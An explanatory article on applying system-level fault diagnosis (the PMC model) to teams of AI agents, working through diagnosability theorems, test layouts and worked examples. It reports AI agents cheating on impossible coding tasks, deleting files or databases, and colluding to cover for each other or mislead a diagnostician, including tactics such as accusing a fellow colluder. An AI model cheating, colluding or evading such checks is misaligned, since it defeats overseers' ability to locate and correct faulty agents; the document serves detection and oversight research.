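# Can groups of AI agents reliably identify which members are misbehaving?

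## What does it mean for a group to find its own faulty members?

System-level diagnosis is the study of how a group of units can identify its faulty members by testing one another. It began at the University of Illinois, where Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) worked out the theory for computers in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*. They expected the next generation of machines to consist of single-chip units with several hundred components each. The units would be impossible to take apart to look for a defect, but they would have enough computing power to test each other.

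The same question now arises for AI agents, programs built around a large language model that carry out tasks with some independence and often work in teams. When a team's work fails, or one agent deletes files it should not have touched, someone has to find out which agent was responsible. Usually one judge, human or machine, reviews the whole record. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) object that such a judge needs expertise in the team's field, has to process the entire history at once, and is the only evaluator on whom the verdict depends. They propose that the agents who did the work examine each other instead.

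But a verdict may be wrong, because the agent doing the testing may itself be faulty. If agent A reports that agent B is misbehaving, then B may be misbehaving, or A may be, or both. Asking agent C about A doesn't settle the question, because C may be misbehaving too. Preparata and colleagues found a method that doesn't require knowing in advance which agents to believe. If there are enough verdicts and a limit on how many members can be faulty, most possible sets of faulty members will contradict at least one verdict. With the right arrangement of tests, only one set is consistent with all of them.

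### The model and its assumptions

The group's members are processors in the classical papers and AI agents here. Each member is either sound or faulty. In a test, one member examines another and returns a verdict, 0 for "sound" or 1 for "faulty". The test graph is a diagram with an arrow from each tester to each member it tests. The syndrome is the full set of verdicts, one per arrow. The task is to identify the faulty members from the syndrome.

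| Tester | Member under test | Possible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| sound | sound | 0 |
| sound | faulty | 1 |
| faulty | sound | 0 or 1 |
| faulty | faulty | 0 or 1 |

This is the PMC model, after the initials of its inventors. Duarte, Ziwich and Albini (2011), in *A Survey of Comparison-Based System-Level Diagnosis*, set out most of what it takes for granted. The full list has five items:

- A sound tester is always right. It never passes a faulty member and never accuses a sound one.
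- A faulty tester may return any verdict at all, including a correct one.
- No member changes from sound to faulty, or back, while the testing is going on.
- At most some known number of members, written *t*, are faulty.
- A reader outside the group sees every verdict and works out the answer.

The 1966 model was meant for broken hardware rather than malicious units. But because it assumes nothing about what a faulty tester reports, its results also hold for a unit that reports whatever would do the most damage. Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* that engineers would now call such faults Byzantine, the term for components that behave arbitrarily. Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2018), in *Corruption Detection on Networks*, describe the same model in terms of truthful and corrupt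 agents, where the corrupt ones may coordinate however they like.

The limit *t* is needed because if every member were faulty, every verdict would be worthless and any syndrome could occur, so "they are all faulty" would fit every possible result. *Generalized PMC model for the hybrid diagnosis of multiprocessor systems* (Zhu, 2017) gives this as the reason for assuming an upper bound, which must be below half the group. The paper also states the condition that the connections between members work, so a bad line cannot make a sound member look faulty.

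Lee and Shin's 1994 survey, *Probabilistic Diagnosis of Multiprocessor Systems*, called it a severe limitation that the exact methods cannot handle faults that come and go, because most faults in real machines are of this kind. Later researchers removed the outside reader and had the members collect the verdicts themselves.

### Five members in a ring

The original example has five members in a circle. Member 1 tests member 2, member 2 tests member 3, and so on until member 5 tests member 1. Suppose that member 3 is faulty and the others are sound. Starting with member 4 and going round, the verdicts are:

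- 4 on 5: 0
- 5 on 1: 0
- 1 on 2: 0
- 2 on 3: 1
- 3 on 4: *x*, which can be 0 or 1, since member 3 is faulty

The syndrome is 0001*x*. A different faulty member would give the same pattern, rotated. To find the faulty member, the reader goes round the ring until they reach three 0s followed by a 1. The member that received that 1 is faulty.

Member 3 is identified as faulty whichever value of *x* it returns. Suppose it returns 0. The only accusation in the ring is then member 2's against member 3. If that accusation were false, member 2 would be faulty, and a sound member 1 would have accused it. Member 1 returned 0, so it would have to be faulty too, which would exceed the limit of one faulty member. Now suppose member 3 returns 1, accusing member 4. If member 3 were sound, member 4 would be faulty, and so would member 2 for accusing a sound member, which would again exceed the limit.

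Five verdicts can form 32 syndromes. If no member is faulty, the syndrome is all zeros. If exactly one of the five is faulty, it can produce two syndromes, depending on *x*, and no other single culprit can produce either of them. These cases account for 11 syndromes. Any of the other 21 means that more than one member is faulty and the limit was wrong.

An incorrect limit on the number of faulty members cannot always be detected from the syndrome. If members 3 and 4 are both faulty, member 2 accuses member 3, as before, but member 3 may pass member 4, and member 4 may pass member 5. Member 3 could have produced the same syndrome alone, so a reader who assumes at most one member is faulty will name member 3 and wrongly clear member 4.

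The two stories can't be told apart because only member 3 tests member 4, and member 3 is faulty in both. *The cyclic diagnosability of Cayley graphs generated by transposition triangle-free unicyclic graphs* (2026), one of many papers that still build on the PMC model, states the general rule. Two candidate sets of faulty members can be told apart if and only if some member outside both sets tests a member in exactly one of them. Here the candidates, {3} and {3, 4}, differ only in member 4, and no member outside both sets tests it.

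Preparata and colleagues show that if at most two members of this ring are faulty, the reader can always be certain of at least one faulty member. In the case above it is member 3, which is faulty in both stories. The reader cannot get the complete list from a single round of testing, but the 2022 paper by Duarte and colleagues is a little too strong in concluding that with two or more faults in this ring there is no way to tell which unit is faulty.

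### Noticing, locating, and getting the right answer anyway

Detecting that something is wrong is much easier than identifying who is at fault. In the ring, any 1 proves that somebody is faulty, because a sound member never accuses another sound member. A 1 must appear whenever the ring contains both sound and faulty members, because at some point in the ring a sound member tests a faulty one. So the reader can detect trouble even when four of the five members are faulty, but can list the faulty members with certainty only when there is at most one.

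Getting a correct result from the group is yet another aim, and it may not involve identifying anybody. If three of five members answer a question correctly, a majority vote gives the right answer, and nobody needs to know which two were wrong. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) built a more refined version for AI agents. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers with its own model, discards a few of those it scores below its own answer, and revises its answer using the rest. They tested this on 100 mathematics problems with four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that always claimed full confidence. When every agent could talk to every other, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% before the exchange to 78% after it. Under an earlier method that relied on each agent's stated confidence, it fell from 81% to 50%. The language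 models were small and are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that the strong agents kept most of their accuracy without the procedure ever producing a list of bad members.

Outvoting faulty members is enough for many purposes. But Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues warned in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) that masking faults this way can hide a gradual and eventually fatal loss of the spare capacity it depends on. A group of five that outvotes two faulty members looks healthy until a third becomes faulty. Voting also doesn't stop an agent that can act on its own. If an agent deletes a database, outvoting it afterward doesn't restore the database, and someone has to know which agent did it to revoke its access.

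### What could count as a test between AI agents

In the classical theory, a test is a diagnostic program in which the tester applies chosen inputs to a unit and examines the outputs. For AI agents, the closest equivalent is a task whose answer the tester already knows. *ProbeAgent* (2026) takes such tasks from existing benchmarks and counts a failure against the agent only after confirming that the instructions, environment and automatic checker agree. These tasks reveal a lack of skill, but to catch cheating, the tester has to offer an opportunity to cheat. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and *Truthgate* (2026) sets coding tasks that are impossible to pass honestly, so every pass is a cheat. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 180 attempts, Opus 5.5 in 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 120. These figures are hard to fit into a theory in which every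 member is either faulty or sound. If Sonnet 5.5 counts as faulty, a tester who gives it one such task will miss the fault about four times in five, however careful the tester is.

An agent can also test a peer by repeating its work. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a protocol that reruns the model on the recorded input, with the same random seed, and compares the two outputs. The sender signs the input, so a compromised agent cannot later replace it with a more innocent one. If the agent never committed to reproducible settings, the protocol returns "inconclusive", an outcome the PMC model does not include. Checking a result can take less work than reproducing it. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) mentions running the unit tests that an agent supplies with its code, and executing an action in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) to see whether it does what the agent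 claims, such as deleting a file.

Most research on blame within AI teams relies on reading logs. For example, the method in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) searches a team's log for the responsible agent and the earliest decisive step. How well this works depends largely on what the log contains. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) compares two kinds of log. One records only what the agents said and the final action, so it consists largely of statements by the agents under suspicion. The other also includes each agent's actual input, the versions of shared data and the receipts for actions.

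Finally, one agent can question another. In the protocol of Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, agents first review the session log and write down what they noticed about themselves and others. They can then question any peer, which answers from its own knowledge of the session. At the end, each agent votes in private on who was at fault. Questioning can reveal things that no log records, but the agent answering may be the one at fault.

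In several of these projects, the researchers' own software examines the agents, rather than a fellow agent. An agent could use most of the same methods on another if it had the necessary access and, for tasks with known answers, knew those answers. None of the methods guarantees that a sound tester is never wrong, which the 1966 theory requires.

### What counts as misbehaving

"Faulty" had a fairly clear meaning for processors, but it can mean many things for an AI agent. Avižienis and colleagues divide the faults that people cause into mistakes they are unaware of, deliberate decisions that turn out badly, incompetence, and malice, all of which have counterparts among AI agents. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) checks coding agents for improper file reads, damage to their working environment, exhausted resources and ignored instructions, any of which could result from carelessness or intent. *Efficient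 Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) notes that harm can result from a malicious request or the sloppy execution of a harmless one.

Lee and colleagues distinguish agents that follow the rules but make mistakes from agents that break the rules, and say that the other agents cannot tell the two apart. This distinction hardly matters for locating the faulty members, since the PMC model allows a faulty tester to return any result. It matters a good deal for deciding what to do with them, because an agent that made an honest error may recover once it sees better answers, whereas a saboteur has to be removed.

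Agents misled by other agents or by tools are a harder case for the theory. *PropGuard* (2026) lists three sources of trouble in the instructions for its diagnosing model: the agent itself, messages from a compromised neighbour, and corrupted output from a tool. A misled agent may be sound when testing starts and faulty before it ends, which the PMC model rules out. Testing might even make the questioner faulty, because it has to read the suspect's replies.

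The word "sound" also fits agents imperfectly, because the PMC model gives each member a single state that covers both its ordinary work and its testing. An agent that does its own work flawlessly but judges its colleagues poorly therefore has to count as faulty, even though it has done nothing that anyone would call misbehaviour. An agent that does its own work badly but judges others well causes no difficulty, since the model allows a faulty tester to be right.

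## How many faulty members can be located?

A group can be sure of locating its faulty members only if they make up less than half of the group. Preparata and colleagues proved that a group needs at least 2*t* + 1 members to be sure of locating up to *t* faulty ones, and that a group of that size can always do it if enough of its members test each other. With enough tests, five members can therefore locate two faulty ones, one more than the ring of five could locate with its five tests, and seven members can locate three.

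A test graph is *t-diagnosable* if the reader can identify every faulty member from any syndrome whenever at most *t* members are faulty. The theorem's standard is strict because one ambiguous syndrome disqualifies a graph, however unlikely that syndrome is. A graph's diagnosability is the largest *t* for which it is *t*-diagnosable. For a group of *n* members, diagnosability is at most (*n* − 1)/2, and it is lower for many graphs because each member also needs at least *t* testers.

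The limit is abrupt. Alon and colleagues retell a puzzle about a factory whose machines test other machines. If 51 machines in a batch of 100 are sound, an inspector can find all 51. If only 50 are sound, the inspector may be unable to find even one. (The stricter limit of one third, familiar from Byzantine agreement, applies when members have to reach agreement among themselves without an outside reader.)

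### Why half is too many

Suppose a group has 2*t* members, *t* Reds and *t* Blues. Up to *t* members may be faulty, and every member tests every other.

- Suppose the Reds are faulty. The Blues are sound, so they pass each other and accuse every Red. The Reds can return any verdicts they like, so let them pass each other and accuse every Blue.
- Suppose instead that the Blues are faulty. The Reds are sound, so they pass each other and accuse every Blue. The Blues can return any verdicts they like, so let them pass each other and accuse every Red.

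The verdicts are the same in both cases because all members pass their own camp and accuse the other. Either camp is small enough to be the faulty one, so the reader cannot tell which one is. The argument also covers smaller groups, including those with an odd number of members, as long as neither camp has more than *t* members.

More testing doesn't help, because the members have already tested everyone and can give the same answers again, even if the reader chooses each question based on the last answer. *Searching for knights and spies* (2014) poses the same problem as a puzzle about knights, who tell the truth, and spies, who may lie. It assumes a strict majority of knights because otherwise the questioner might ask every permitted question and still be unable to identify anyone with certainty.

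The reader can't be sure about even one member. In *On diagnosability of large multiprocessor networks*, Ahlswede and Aydinian (2007) use the term "consistent fault set" for any set of members that could be the faulty ones, given the verdicts. The Reds and the Blues are both such sets here. They have no member in common, so any member might be sound, and together they include everyone, so any member might be faulty. The limit therefore also applies to sequential diagnosis, in which the reader only has to find one faulty member, replace it and test again.

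### Why a majority is enough

Now suppose the group has at least 2*t* + 1 members and everyone tests everyone. The proof by Preparata and colleagues relies on loops of approvals. Say that A passes B, B passes C, and C passes A. If A is sound, its verdict is right and B is sound. Then B's verdict is right and C is sound, and so on round the loop. The same reasoning works from any starting point, so one sound member makes the whole loop sound. A loop of approvals therefore consists entirely of sound members or entirely of faulty ones. (The loop has to close. In an open chain, a faulty member could come first and pass a sound one.)

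A loop of *t* + 1 members can't be entirely faulty, because at most *t* members are, so everyone in it is sound. Such a loop must exist, because the group has at least *t* + 1 sound members and they all pass each other. Once the reader has found the loop, the test results from any one of its members show which of the others are faulty, because that member has tested everyone else and judged them all correctly.

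Wildon (2009), in *Knights, spies, games and ballot sequences*, describes a method that is even simpler to state, which is to ask all the other members about each member and accept the majority answer. This works if fewer than half the members are faulty. In a group of ten, at most four members are then faulty, and it would take five liars among a member's nine judges to produce a wrong majority. Ties are possible in a group with an odd number of members, but a tie means that the member is sound. For example, if three members of a group of seven pass member X and three accuse it, X must be sound. If X were faulty, the three who passed it would be faulty too, which makes four, one more than the limit.

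Several accusation thresholds will often work for identifying faulty members. If at most *t* of the *n* members are faulty, a sound member receives at most *t* accusations, all from faulty members, while a faulty member receives at least *n* − *t*, from all the sound ones. Any threshold above *t* and no higher than *n* − *t* separates the two groups. Butler and Rosen proved in *Properties of c-Correctability in Self-Diagnosing Systems* that the same range works for an automatic rule that switches off any unit that fails enough tests by units still running.

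With ten members and at most two faulty, any threshold from 3 to 8 accusations for switching a member off will work. A threshold near the middle is safer, because any value from 4 to 7 still gives the right result if a third member turns out to be faulty. At a threshold of 3, the three faulty members can get all seven sound ones switched off, leaving nobody to accuse them. At a threshold of 8, the faulty members can't switch anyone else off, but they stay on because only seven sound members accuse them.

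### Seven members, three of them faulty

Suppose members 5, 6 and 7 are faulty and collude by passing each other and accusing everyone else. Each row of the table shows one tester's verdicts.

| Tester | on 1 | on 2 | on 3 | on 4 | on 5 | on 6 | on 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
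| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The reader knows that at most three members are faulty. Member 1 passes 2, 2 passes 3, 3 passes 4, and 4 passes 1. These four members form a loop too large to be entirely faulty, so all four are sound, and any of their rows identifies 5, 6 and 7 as faulty. Members 5, 6 and 7 also form a loop, but all three could be faulty. Counting accusations gives the same result, since members 1 to 4 receive three each and members 5 to 7 receive four each.

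The colluders would have been identified whatever verdicts they gave. Every sound member accuses them, so they can't join a loop that contains a sound member, and they have one member too few to form a convincing loop by themselves.

### Six members, three of them faulty

With one sound member fewer, the same behaviour defeats the reader. Members 4, 5 and 6 are now the faulty ones.

| Tester | on 1 | on 2 | on 3 | on 4 | on 5 | on 6 |
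|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Everyone receives two approvals and three accusations. There are two loops of three, and either could be the faulty one.

The collusion fails, however, if one colluder accuses another. If member 4 accuses member 5, then 4, 5 and 6 can't all be sound, because sound members never accuse each other. The only remaining way to have at least three sound members is for 1, 2 and 3 to be sound, so the reader can identify the faulty ones. A group with too few sound members may therefore still locate its faulty members, but this is not guaranteed.

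### Seven members, four of them faulty

All 42 verdicts in the table for seven members could be the same if members 1, 2, 3 and 4 were the faulty ones. Members 5, 6 and 7 would be sound, so they would pass each other and accuse the other four. Members 1 to 4 would be colluding, so they would pass each other and accuse 5, 6 and 7.

A reader who still believes that at most three members are faulty will conclude, as before, that members 1 to 4 must be sound because they form a loop of four, and that 5, 6 and 7 must be faulty. In fact, 5, 6 and 7 are the only sound members.

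As in the ring of five, the reader cannot tell from the verdicts that the limit was wrong, because three faulty members could have produced the same table. This is the method's most serious weakness. The reader has to get *t* from another source, such as a record of how often components of this kind fail.

Four faulty members out of seven are unlikely to mislead the reader by accident. Between them they return 24 verdicts, which can form 16,777,216 combinations, and only one of these leads the reader to name the wrong members. In that combination, all four pass each other and accuse all three outsiders. If even one verdict differs, no list of three or fewer faulty members will fit the verdicts, and the reader will know that the limit was wrong. Broken processors would hardly ever produce the misleading combination, but colluders can produce it by following a very simple rule, and agents that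 share the same mistaken idea of what counts as misbehaviour might produce it without colluding.

A reader who only counts accusations can miss the warning. Suppose member 4 mistakenly passes member 5. Member 5 then receives only three accusations, so the reader clears members 1 to 5 and convicts 6 and 7. But members 1, 2 and 3 accuse member 5, so the five cleared members can't all be sound. The reader can catch this by checking that the cleared members all pass one another.

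Knowing that exactly four members are faulty would help, but colluders can get round it. In the original table, the only list of four that fits is 1, 2, 3 and 4. The colluders can avoid leaving a single answer by accusing one of their own, a tactic that Alon and colleagues use in their version of the two-camp proof. Suppose members 4, 5, 6 and 7 are faulty, and 4, 5 and 6 accuse member 7 as well as the sound members. There are now two camps of three, and both accuse member 7. The reader can be sure that member 7 is faulty, but can't tell which camp is sound.

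Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan (2018) concede in *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* that corrupt members may not be a minority in real auditing networks. The theorem assumes that most members are sound, and experiments would have to establish whether that is true of a team of AI agents.

### What a reader can conclude from a weaker bound

Accusations can give a minimum number of faulty members without any assumed upper bound. Each accusation involves at least one faulty member, so there are at least as many faulty members as accusing pairs that share no members. In the table for seven members, 1 accuses 5, 2 accuses 6 and 3 accuses 7, so at least three members are faulty, whichever camp is faulty.

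Jin and colleagues combine this with an upper limit, *b*, on the number of faulty members. Whenever one member accuses another, the reader removes both, until no accusations remain. Each removal takes out at least one faulty member, so after *i* removals at most *b* − *i* faulty members remain. Any set of remaining members linked by mutual approvals must be sound if it has more than *b* − *i* members. In the table for seven, removing three pairs leaves only member 4. If *b* is 3, no faulty members can remain, so member 4 is sound and its verdicts show which of the others are faulty. If *b* is 4, one faulty member could remain, so the reader can't conclude that member 4 is sound.

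A reader who doubts the limit can also demand a longer loop of approvals before naming anyone. With seven members who all test each other, the loop argument gives these guarantees:

| Loop the reader requires | Finds every faulty member if there are at most | Never gives a wrong answer if there are at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 members | 3 | 3 |
| 5 members | 2 | 4 |
| 6 members | 1 | 5 |
| 7 members | 0 | 6 |

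If the reader had required a loop of five members, the four colluders would have failed. The longest loop in the table has four members, so the reader would have reported that too many members might be faulty and named nobody. However, the reader must then also name nobody when only three members are faulty, because the verdicts can be identical to those with four colluders.

Vaidya and Pradhan (1991), in *System level diagnosis*, introduced this kind of compromise as "safe diagnosis". They were concerned about disturbances that corrupt many processors at once. A system that detects such a disturbance can switch to another method of diagnosis, or at least shut down safely. Thulasiraman and Su, in *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors*, describe the compromise as giving up a little ability to locate faults for a much greater ability to detect them. That seems a good trade when accusing the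 wrong member would do more harm than stopping work.

Nobody has to choose a limit on the number of faulty members in advance. Chessa and Santi (2003), in *Fault Diagnosis of Grid Structures*, studied processors that test only their neighbours in a grid. Their algorithm's diagnosis may be incomplete, but it is correct as long as the number of faulty processors is below a bound that depends on the test results. In simulations of square grids, Chessa (2001), in *Correct and almost complete diagnosis of processor grids*, found that an algorithm with this kind of bound was very likely to be correct as long as fewer than half the processors were faulty.

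When every member tests every other member, the length of the longest loop of approvals can serve as the bound. If six of seven members form a loop and accuse the seventh, the seventh is faulty unless at least six members are, which most readers would be willing to rule out. For the table with two camps, the reader would report that members 5, 6 and 7 are faulty unless at least four members are, which is true whichever camp is faulty.

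## Who has to test whom?

When every member tests every other, a group of seven runs 42 tests and a group of 100 runs 9,900. That takes a lot of computation if each test requires one AI agent to reread another's work, and many of the tests are unnecessary. Seven members can identify three faulty ones with 21 tests if the tests are assigned to the right pairs.

### Every member needs *t* testers

Preparata and colleagues proved that in a *t*-diagnosable group every member has at least *t* testers. If a member X had fewer, all of X's testers could be faulty, and no sound member would test X. Two lists of faulty members could then fit the verdicts equally well: X's testers alone, or X's testers plus X. Neither list has more than *t* names, so the limit of *t* faulty members doesn't rule out either. The ring of five failed for this reason when two of its members were faulty.

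If each of *n* members needs *t* testers, locating all the faulty members at once takes at least *nt* tests. In the smallest possible group, with 2*t* + 1 members, that is exactly half as many tests as if every member tested every other member.

### The circular design

Preparata and colleagues also found an arrangement that needs only this minimum. The members form a circle, and each tests the next *t*. For five members, two of them faulty, member 1 tests 2 and 3, member 2 tests 3 and 4, and so on around the circle.

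The table shows the ten tests and the verdicts they produce when members 3 and 4 are faulty. A blank means there is no test, and *x* can be 0 or 1.

| Tester | on 1 | on 2 | on 3 | on 4 | on 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | 1 | | |
| 2 | | – | 1 | 1 | |
| 3 | | | – | *x* | *x* |
| 4 | *x* | | | – | *x* |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | | | – |

The simple ring could not identify these two faults. Here, member 5 passes member 1, and member 1 passes member 2. If member 2 were faulty, member 1 would be faulty for passing it, and member 5 would be faulty for passing member 1. That would make three faulty members, one more than the two present. So member 2 is sound, and its accusations against members 3 and 4 are correct.

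If the faulty members aren't neighbours, the sound ones can still test one another. Suppose members 2 and 4 are faulty. Member 1 passes 3, 3 passes 5, and 5 passes 1. This loop of approvals has three members, one more than the limit on faulty members, so all three are sound. Member 1 accuses 2, and member 3 accuses 4.

The proof for larger groups uses the same two cases. If there are never *t* faulty members in a row, the gaps between sound members are short enough that each sound member tests the next sound one, and together they form a loop of more than *t*. If *t* faulty members are in a row, everyone else is sound and forms a chain of at least *t* + 1 members, each passing the next. The last member of that chain must be sound, and it tests all *t* of the faulty ones.

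Members can also test at wider steps. In a group of five, each could test the members two and four places ahead, which is the same design with the members in a different order. This works whenever the step and the group size have no common factor other than 1. It fails in a group of nine with steps of three, because the steps from any member keep returning to the same three members.

### Telling two lists apart

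The general rule from the ring of five is that the reader can tell two candidate lists of faulty members apart exactly when some member on neither list tests a member that is on only one list.

A tester on neither list is sound whichever list is right. If it tests a disputed member, meaning one on only one of the lists, its verdict will be 1 if the list naming that member is right and 0 if the other is, so the verdict identifies the correct list. Without such a test, the faulty members can make the two cases look identical. Testers on neither list give the same verdicts in both cases because they test no disputed members. A tester on only one list can, when faulty, return the same verdicts it would if sound. A tester on both lists is faulty in either case and can return anything, including the same verdicts in both.

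A test graph is *t*-diagnosable if every pair of lists with at most *t* names each passes this check. With 20 members and at most five faulty, there are 21,700 possible lists and about 235 million pairs to check.

Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, replaced the comparison of lists with conditions on the test graph itself. A test graph is *t*-diagnosable if and only if it meets all three:

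- The group has at least 2*t* + 1 members.
- Every member has at least *t* testers.
- For every whole number *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, any *n* − 2*t* + *p* members between them test more than *p* members outside their own set.

The condition about outsiders ensures that the sound members test enough of the others. Suppose that some set of *n* − 2*t* + *p* members tests only *p* of the 2*t* − *p* outsiders. Put those *p* outsiders on both lists, and divide the other 2*t* − 2*p* equally between the lists. Each list then has *t* names, and nobody outside the lists tests a member who is on only one of them, so the reader can't choose between the lists. In a group of the minimum size, the condition simplifies to requiring that any *k* members, for *k* up to *t*, together test at least *k* outsiders.

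A group can fail this condition even when every member has plenty of testers. Suppose that members 1 to 4 all test each other and member 5, but member 5 tests nobody. That makes 16 tests, six more than the circular design, and gives every member at least three testers. Now suppose that two members are faulty. Members 1 and 2 pass each other and accuse 3 and 4, members 3 and 4 pass each other and accuse 1 and 2, and all four pass member 5. The reader can't tell which pair is faulty. Member 5 is sound and could settle the dispute if it tested any of the others.

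Hakimi and Amin also proved that the first two conditions are enough when no two members test each other. To see why, suppose that the reader can't tell two lists apart, that *c* members are on both, and that *d* are on only one.

- Each of the *d* disputed members has at least *t* testers, all of them on the lists. At most *c* of these testers are on both lists, so at least *t* − *c* are themselves in dispute. The disputed members therefore carry out at least *d*(*t* − *c*) tests on one another.
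- If no two members test each other, there is at most one test per pair, or *d*(*d* − 1)/2 in all. So *d* must be at least 2(*t* − *c*) + 1.
- But each list has at most *t* names, of which *c* are shared, so *d* is at most 2(*t* − *c*). This is a contradiction.

In the circular design, no two members test each other, so it works for any group of at least 2*t* + 1 members. A group of 100 with at most five faulty members needs 500 tests instead of 9,900.

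### Layouts used for AI agents

The same conditions give the diagnosability of the usual ways of organising a team of agents.

| Who tests whom | Diagnosability | What keeps it from being higher |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: each agent tests the next | 0 | Nobody tests the first agent |
| Coordinator tests the workers, and nobody tests the coordinator | 0 | The coordinator has no tester |
| Coordinator and workers test each other (two or more workers) | 1 | Each worker has one tester |
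| One-way ring of three or more | 1 | Each agent has one tester |
| Two-way ring of five or more | 2 | Each agent has two testers |
| Seven agents who all test each other | 3 | Faulty agents must be fewer than half |

Nobody tests the first agent in the pipeline, so if it is faulty but returns a correct verdict on the second, the verdicts are the same as those from a team with no faults. If each agent instead reviews the work it receives, nobody tests the last agent. In both cases, having the agent at the other end test the untested one turns the pipeline into a ring and raises its diagnosability to 1.

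With a coordinator and at least two workers, the reader can find a single culprit. A sound coordinator accuses the faulty worker, and the other workers vouch for the coordinator. If the coordinator is faulty, every worker accuses it. But if two agents may be faulty, a faulty coordinator can cover for a faulty worker, because no other agent tests the workers. Adding workers doesn't change this, so a group with one coordinator and 50 workers still has a diagnosability of 1.

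In a two-way ring, each agent tests both its neighbours. If the ring has at least five agents, the results can identify up to two faulty members. They would be ambiguous only if two different lists, each naming at most two suspects, both fitted them. The members on both lists would then have to separate those on just one list from those on neither. Separating a stretch of the ring from the rest takes two members, which would fill both lists and make them identical. The only other possibility is that the two lists together cover the whole ring, but they can name at most four members. A two-way ring of five agents uses ten tests to locate up to two faulty members, the same as the circular design. A two-way ring of 100 agents also locates only two.

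The test graph doesn't have to match the paths along which agents exchange work. Processors can usually test only the units they are wired to, but an AI agent can test any agent whose work it can read. A pipeline can therefore keep its order of work and still use the circular design for testing.

### The cost of working out the answer

Once the tests are finished, whoever reads the results has to work out which members are faulty. When everyone tests everyone, counting accusations is enough, but with fewer tests the counts may not separate the sound members from the faulty ones. In *On the Computational Complexity of System Diagnosis*, Fujiwara and Kinoshita (1978) showed that several problems of this kind are NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They did find fast methods for single rings.

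Every accusation involves at least one faulty member, so the list must include at least one party to each accusation. Such a set is a vertex cover, and finding the smallest one is NP-complete for graphs in general. *An 0(n2.5) Fault Identification Algorithm for Diagnosable Systems* (Dahbura and Masson, 1984) showed that *t*-diagnosable graphs have a structure that makes the search quick, with a number of steps that grows as *n* to the power 2.5. *A O(t3+|E|) fault identification algorithm for diagnosable systems* (Sullivan, 1988) reduced this to *t*³ plus the number of tests, which is far fewer steps when few members can be faulty. For 1,000 members, at most ten of them faulty, and the minimum of 10,000 tests, the two formulas give about 32 million and 11,000 steps, ignoring constant factors.

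*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applies the theory to the software modules that a self-driving car uses to work out where it is, and describes these methods as fast enough to run while the car is moving. For AI agents, the arithmetic would take very little computation compared with the tests.

Finding the diagnosability of a given test graph is a separate problem. According to Antonante and colleagues, a naive check of the Hakimi–Amin conditions takes a number of steps that grows as *n* to the power *t* + 2, but Thulasiraman and Su credit Sullivan with a method that doesn't scale this badly. Dahbura and Masson proposed an alternative version of the conditions. Ten years later, Radoytchevsky and Shalaev (1994), in *Comments on "An O(n2.5) fault identification algorithm for diagnosable systems"*, found test graphs that satisfy this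 version without being *t*-diagnosable, and supplied the missing condition.

### Large networks with few links

Much of the later research is about large regular networks in which each processor tests only those it is directly linked to. The standard example is the hypercube. Each member has a label of *d* binary digits and links to the *d* members whose labels differ from its own in one digit. With ten digits there are 1,024 members, each with ten links. In principle, the reader could locate up to 511 faulty members, since the sound ones would still be a majority, but the diagnosability of this hypercube is only 10 because each member has only ten testers.

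Chang, Chang and Chen (2004) proved in *Diagnosabilities of Regular Networks* that in many networks, the number of misbehaving members that can be identified reaches the number of links per member. This holds whenever every member has the same number of links, *r* (at least two), no three members all link to each other, and no two members have exactly the same neighbours.

Their proof starts from two lists of at most *r* names that the reader can't tell apart. If a member, U, is on only one list, all *r* of its neighbours must be on at least one. Fewer than *r* members are on both lists, so at least one of U's neighbours, V, is also on only one list, and all of V's neighbours must be listed too. U and V have no neighbour in common, because that would make a triangle, so together they have 2*r* neighbours. These fill every place on the two lists, so no name is on both. Each of U's other neighbours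 is therefore also on only one list, and by the same argument its *r* neighbours are all listed and none is shared with U. They must then be exactly V's neighbours, which the theorem rules out.

Araki and Shibata, in *(t, k)-Diagnosable System*, point out that these values are small compared with the size of the networks. In the hypercube, one particular arrangement keeps the value low. If all ten neighbours of a member are faulty, the reader can't tell whether that member is faulty too. Every other member might be easy to diagnose, but the definition of diagnosability doesn't allow a single doubtful one.

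### Assuming that nobody is surrounded

In *Conditional Diagnosability Measures for Large Multiprocessor Systems*, Lai, Tan and colleagues proposed assuming that every member, sound or faulty, has at least one sound neighbour. "Conditional diagnosability" is the largest number of faulty members that someone reading the test results can always locate under this assumption. For a hypercube with *d* links per member, it is 4(*d* − 2) + 1. With ten links, the guarantee rises from 10 faulty members to 33 with no extra tests.

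The next arrangement in which the reader can fail is a square of four members and its 32 surrounding neighbours. If those 32 and two adjacent corners of the square are faulty, the reader may be unable to tell which two corners are faulty. This requires 34 faulty members, so the most the reader can always locate is 33.

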